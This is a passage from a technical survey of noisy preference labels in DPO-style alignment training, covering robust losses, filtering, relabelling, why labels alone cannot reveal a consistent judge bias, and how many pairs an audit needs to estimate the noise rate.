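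Much of the improvement may not come from correcting wrong labels. Even without injected flips, ROPO beat DPO on the Reddit summaries by 16 points (79.0% against 63.0%), and the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 3. Liang and colleagues take ROPO's lead as evidence that the original labels were noisy, but the extra answers or the different loss could also explain it.

A better policy is weak evidence that a method correctly identified which labels were wrong. Luo and colleagues' method weights labels by their estimated reliability. When trained with 30% of labels flipped, its policy won 55.1% of comparisons against a policy trained by DPO on the original labels. Reversing every flip would only have restored the original labels, which should give a win rate of about 50%. Either the original labels contained many errors, or the method helps in some other way. PLC-DPO, which estimates whether each label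 is clean, flipped or tied, did about as well in their tests, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance.

RE-PO's result is useful because the label errors are natural, but it depends on the starting value of η. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only 30.9% to 31.4% with three other starting values. RE-PO also did better on MultiPref, where it could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators, and Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model's preferences were badly wrong, because it would give high confidence to incorrect labels.

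The test of FA-DPO matched the method's assumptions more closely than real data would. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a formula of the same type as their flip model, and flipped every pair whose calculated probability exceeded 80%. They made the task harder by giving the flip model only the answers' lengths. Without injected flips, FA-DPO raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate unchanged at about 67%.

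### Changing the data

**Repeated labels** reduce random errors. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority of three labels is wrong 10.4% of the time. But a fixed labelling budget may be better spent on new pairs. By the earlier data formula, training on single labels with 20% noise requires 2.8 times as many labels as training on clean data. Using majorities of three requires 1.6 times as many pairs, and therefore 4.8 times as many labels. Repeating labels makes more sense when pairs are scarce or when the model is likely to memorise individual errors.

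**Margin thresholds** remove pairs with close scores. *PORT* (2026) describes methods that score both answers with a reward model and drop the pair if the gap is too small. Xu and colleagues applied a similar filter before deliberately flipping labels, keeping only UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5, which removed about 31% of the training pairs.

A threshold on the score gap works well only when most errors occur on close pairs, as they did in ReFigBench. It doesn't remove wrong labels caused by a strong bias, such as when a judge scores long answers much higher than short ones.

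Filtering labels by agreement between labellers removes errors that the labellers do not share. Qwen's developers applied such a filter to step labels. This works only if the labellers make different mistakes, but judges from different companies often make the same ones.

**Relabelling** keeps doubtful pairs and tries to correct them, as Argilla did with the Orca pairs. It requires more confidence than removal because swapping a correct label makes it wrong. If 60% of suspicious labels are wrong, as among those ROPO removed, swapping them all makes the other 40% wrong. Removing all of these pairs eliminates the wrong labels but leaves less training data.

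When one image looks better but another follows the prompt more closely, a person's overall choice between them may hide that conflict. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this with Semi-DPO, which first trains a model on pairs where these qualities favour the same image, then uses that model to relabel the conflicting pairs. They report better agreement with human preferences without additional human labels. The method assumes that the model can learn from clear cases how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, which may not be true.

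**A small trusted set** can show the developer how to weight the other labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, analyse training with two nested goals. The inner one trains a policy on weighted noisy pairs, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the policy does well on trusted pairs. In the ideal case, the weights satisfy

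weight of labels for A / weight of labels for B = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

where p is the true preference for A and q is the share of noisy labels that favour A. For p = 90% and q = 74%, labels for A need 3.2 times the weight of labels for B.

The trusted pairs are necessary because the developer does not know p. Qu and colleagues try to do without them. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and choose weights that keep the policy's preference the same for both versions of the prompt. They report the clearest gains when labels are flipped at random at medium and high rates. But a policy that always prefers the longer answer also has the same preference for both versions, so checking for consistency cannot detect this kind of error.

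### When hard pairs run out of clean labels

A strict agreement rule can exhaust the supply of useful labels, as happened with the shopping reranker in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (September 2026). Two judges, from the Qwen and Gemma families, compared products for each query, and the developers kept a pair only if both judges chose the same product in both presentation orders.

After training the reranker on about 4,400 judged pairs, the developers sent the judges the pairs whose reranker scores were closest. The first round raised accuracy on easy development pairs from 83.6% to 84.4%. Accuracy stalled in further rounds, and the share of pairs with a clean, agreed label fell from 26% to 6%.

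The developers attribute the fall to the reranker's progress. Training pushed its scores towards the extremes, so the pairs with the closest scores came to contain either two good products or two bad ones. The judges rated most of these pairs as ties. A robust loss could not have helped, because the problem was a lack of labels rather than wrong labels.

In some of the discarded pairs, one product may have been better than the other. In the developers' benchmark, built from similar traffic, three judges compared 23,000 pairs of products with neighbouring ranks. The Gemma judge reached a consistent verdict on 43.0% of pairs, a DeepSeek judge on 30.8% and the Qwen judge on 8.5%. Judges chose opposite products on 0.6% of pairs, and all three called a tie on 53.7%. The number of ties therefore depends heavily on the judge. Requiring the Qwen judge's agreement would discard at least 91.5% of such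 pairs, including any where it missed a real preference.

Agreement filters also make the remaining data easier. Every reranker and baseline in the benchmark was 20 to 26 points less accurate on pairs that only one judge decided than on pairs that all three decided the same way. A developer who checks a reranker only on agreed pairs will overestimate its accuracy on the rest.

The developers trained their smaller models to reproduce the 8-billion-parameter reranker's scores for about 135,000 queries and products, before a final stage of training on judged pairs. This worked better than training them only on judged pairs. It provides many more training examples, but the smaller models can also learn the larger one's mistakes.

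When a query stated a budget, the developers did not need a judge, because a program can check whether a product's price is over the limit. A 600-million-parameter model trained on labels from this kind of check reached 94.7% accuracy on the budget test. Rerankers trained on the judged pairs had learned to favour cheaper products but not to respect the limit.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal a consistent bias

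No loss function or filter can detect from the labels alone whether a proxy is consistently biased. Suppose a judge compares a long and a short answer to each of many medical questions and picks the long one 74% of the time. Several combinations of true preferences and judging errors would produce the same result.

| People who prefer the long answer | Judge's flip probability | Judge picks the long answer |
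|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% |
| 26% | 100% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% | 74% |

The judge is a perfect proxy in the first row and wrong about most pairs in the last. A training method receives the same answers and labels in all four rows, so it produces the same model, which cannot be right in both the first row and the last. More labels from the same source do not help, as with the swapped medical labels earlier.

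*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the argument in general form for classification. If the model is flexible enough, many error patterns can fit the same noisy labels, each implying a different set of clean labels.

The corrections rely on assumptions to select among the rows. DPO assumes the first row is true, and rDPO with ε set to 20% assumes the second. A symmetric loss rules out the last two rows by assuming that most labels are correct. FA-DPO allows flip probabilities above one half, but the row it selects depends on what the policy learned during the warm-up, mainly from the same labels.

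A language model already has some medical knowledge before this training, so its own preferences add information about which row is right. But those preferences are another proxy, and if the model and the judge make the same mistake, their agreement will support the wrong row.

Statistical assumptions can also narrow the choice. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) mentions the common assumptions that labels with small losses are correct and that some items certainly have clean labels. For example, suppose the noise rate is the same for every pair and everyone would agree on the clearest pairs. If 80% of the labels on those pairs favour one answer, the noise rate must be 20%. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that methods for handling item-dependent errors also need assumptions, such as an upper limit on the error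 rate.

Several independent labels for each item can replace some of these assumptions. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three "informative" noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify errors that vary between items. A label is informative if its probabilities depend on the true answer. Three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time produce the same pattern of votes as three that are each wrong 80% of the time if the true answers are also reversed, so the developer must still assume that the judges are right more often than not. The result also does not apply to judges that share errors.

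### How large an audit has to be

The practical reply is that a small sample of pairs with trustworthy labels can distinguish between the rows. If the true reversal rate is ε and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, the number of pairs needed is about

n = 1.96² × ε(1 − ε) / d²

The table applies this to a reversal rate of 10%. The last column assumes that the people who check the pairs are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the proxy, and that the developer corrects for this with the earlier formula.

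| Precision wanted | Pairs, perfect reference | Pairs, 5% errors in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 139 | 229 |
| ± 3 points | 385 | 635 |
| ± 2 points | 865 | 1,428 |

These figures count only pairs that both the proxy and the reference order. In the earlier 1,000-pair example, the reference tied about 15% of the pairs that the proxy ordered, so a developer would have to check about 450 pairs to obtain 385 usable ones. The figures also hold only if each pair comes from a different question.

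Estimating the noise rate to within three percentage points is accurate enough for a useful correction. If 90% of people share a preference and 10% of labels are flipped, 82% of labels support that preference. If the audit's estimate of the noise rate is anywhere between 7% and 13%, rDPO's target margin is between 1.9 and 2.6, close to the correct 2.2.

The average rate of reversed pairs can be low even when most pairs in one group are reversed. If medical questions make up a tenth of the data, a random sample of 385 pairs will contain about 38 of them, enough to reveal a serious problem if the developer looks at them separately. A subject that makes up 1% of the data will supply only about four pairs, so it is better to draw at least 20 pairs from each group that might have its own errors. If the proxy is wrong 80% of the time in one group, the chance that fewer than half of 20 pairs are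 reversed is below one in a thousand. This works only for groups that the developer thinks to check, such as those defined by subject, length or the model that wrote the answer.

Once an audit has found such a group, the correction is simple. Setting ε to 80% in the rDPO formula gives the same loss as swapping every label in the group and setting ε to 20%.
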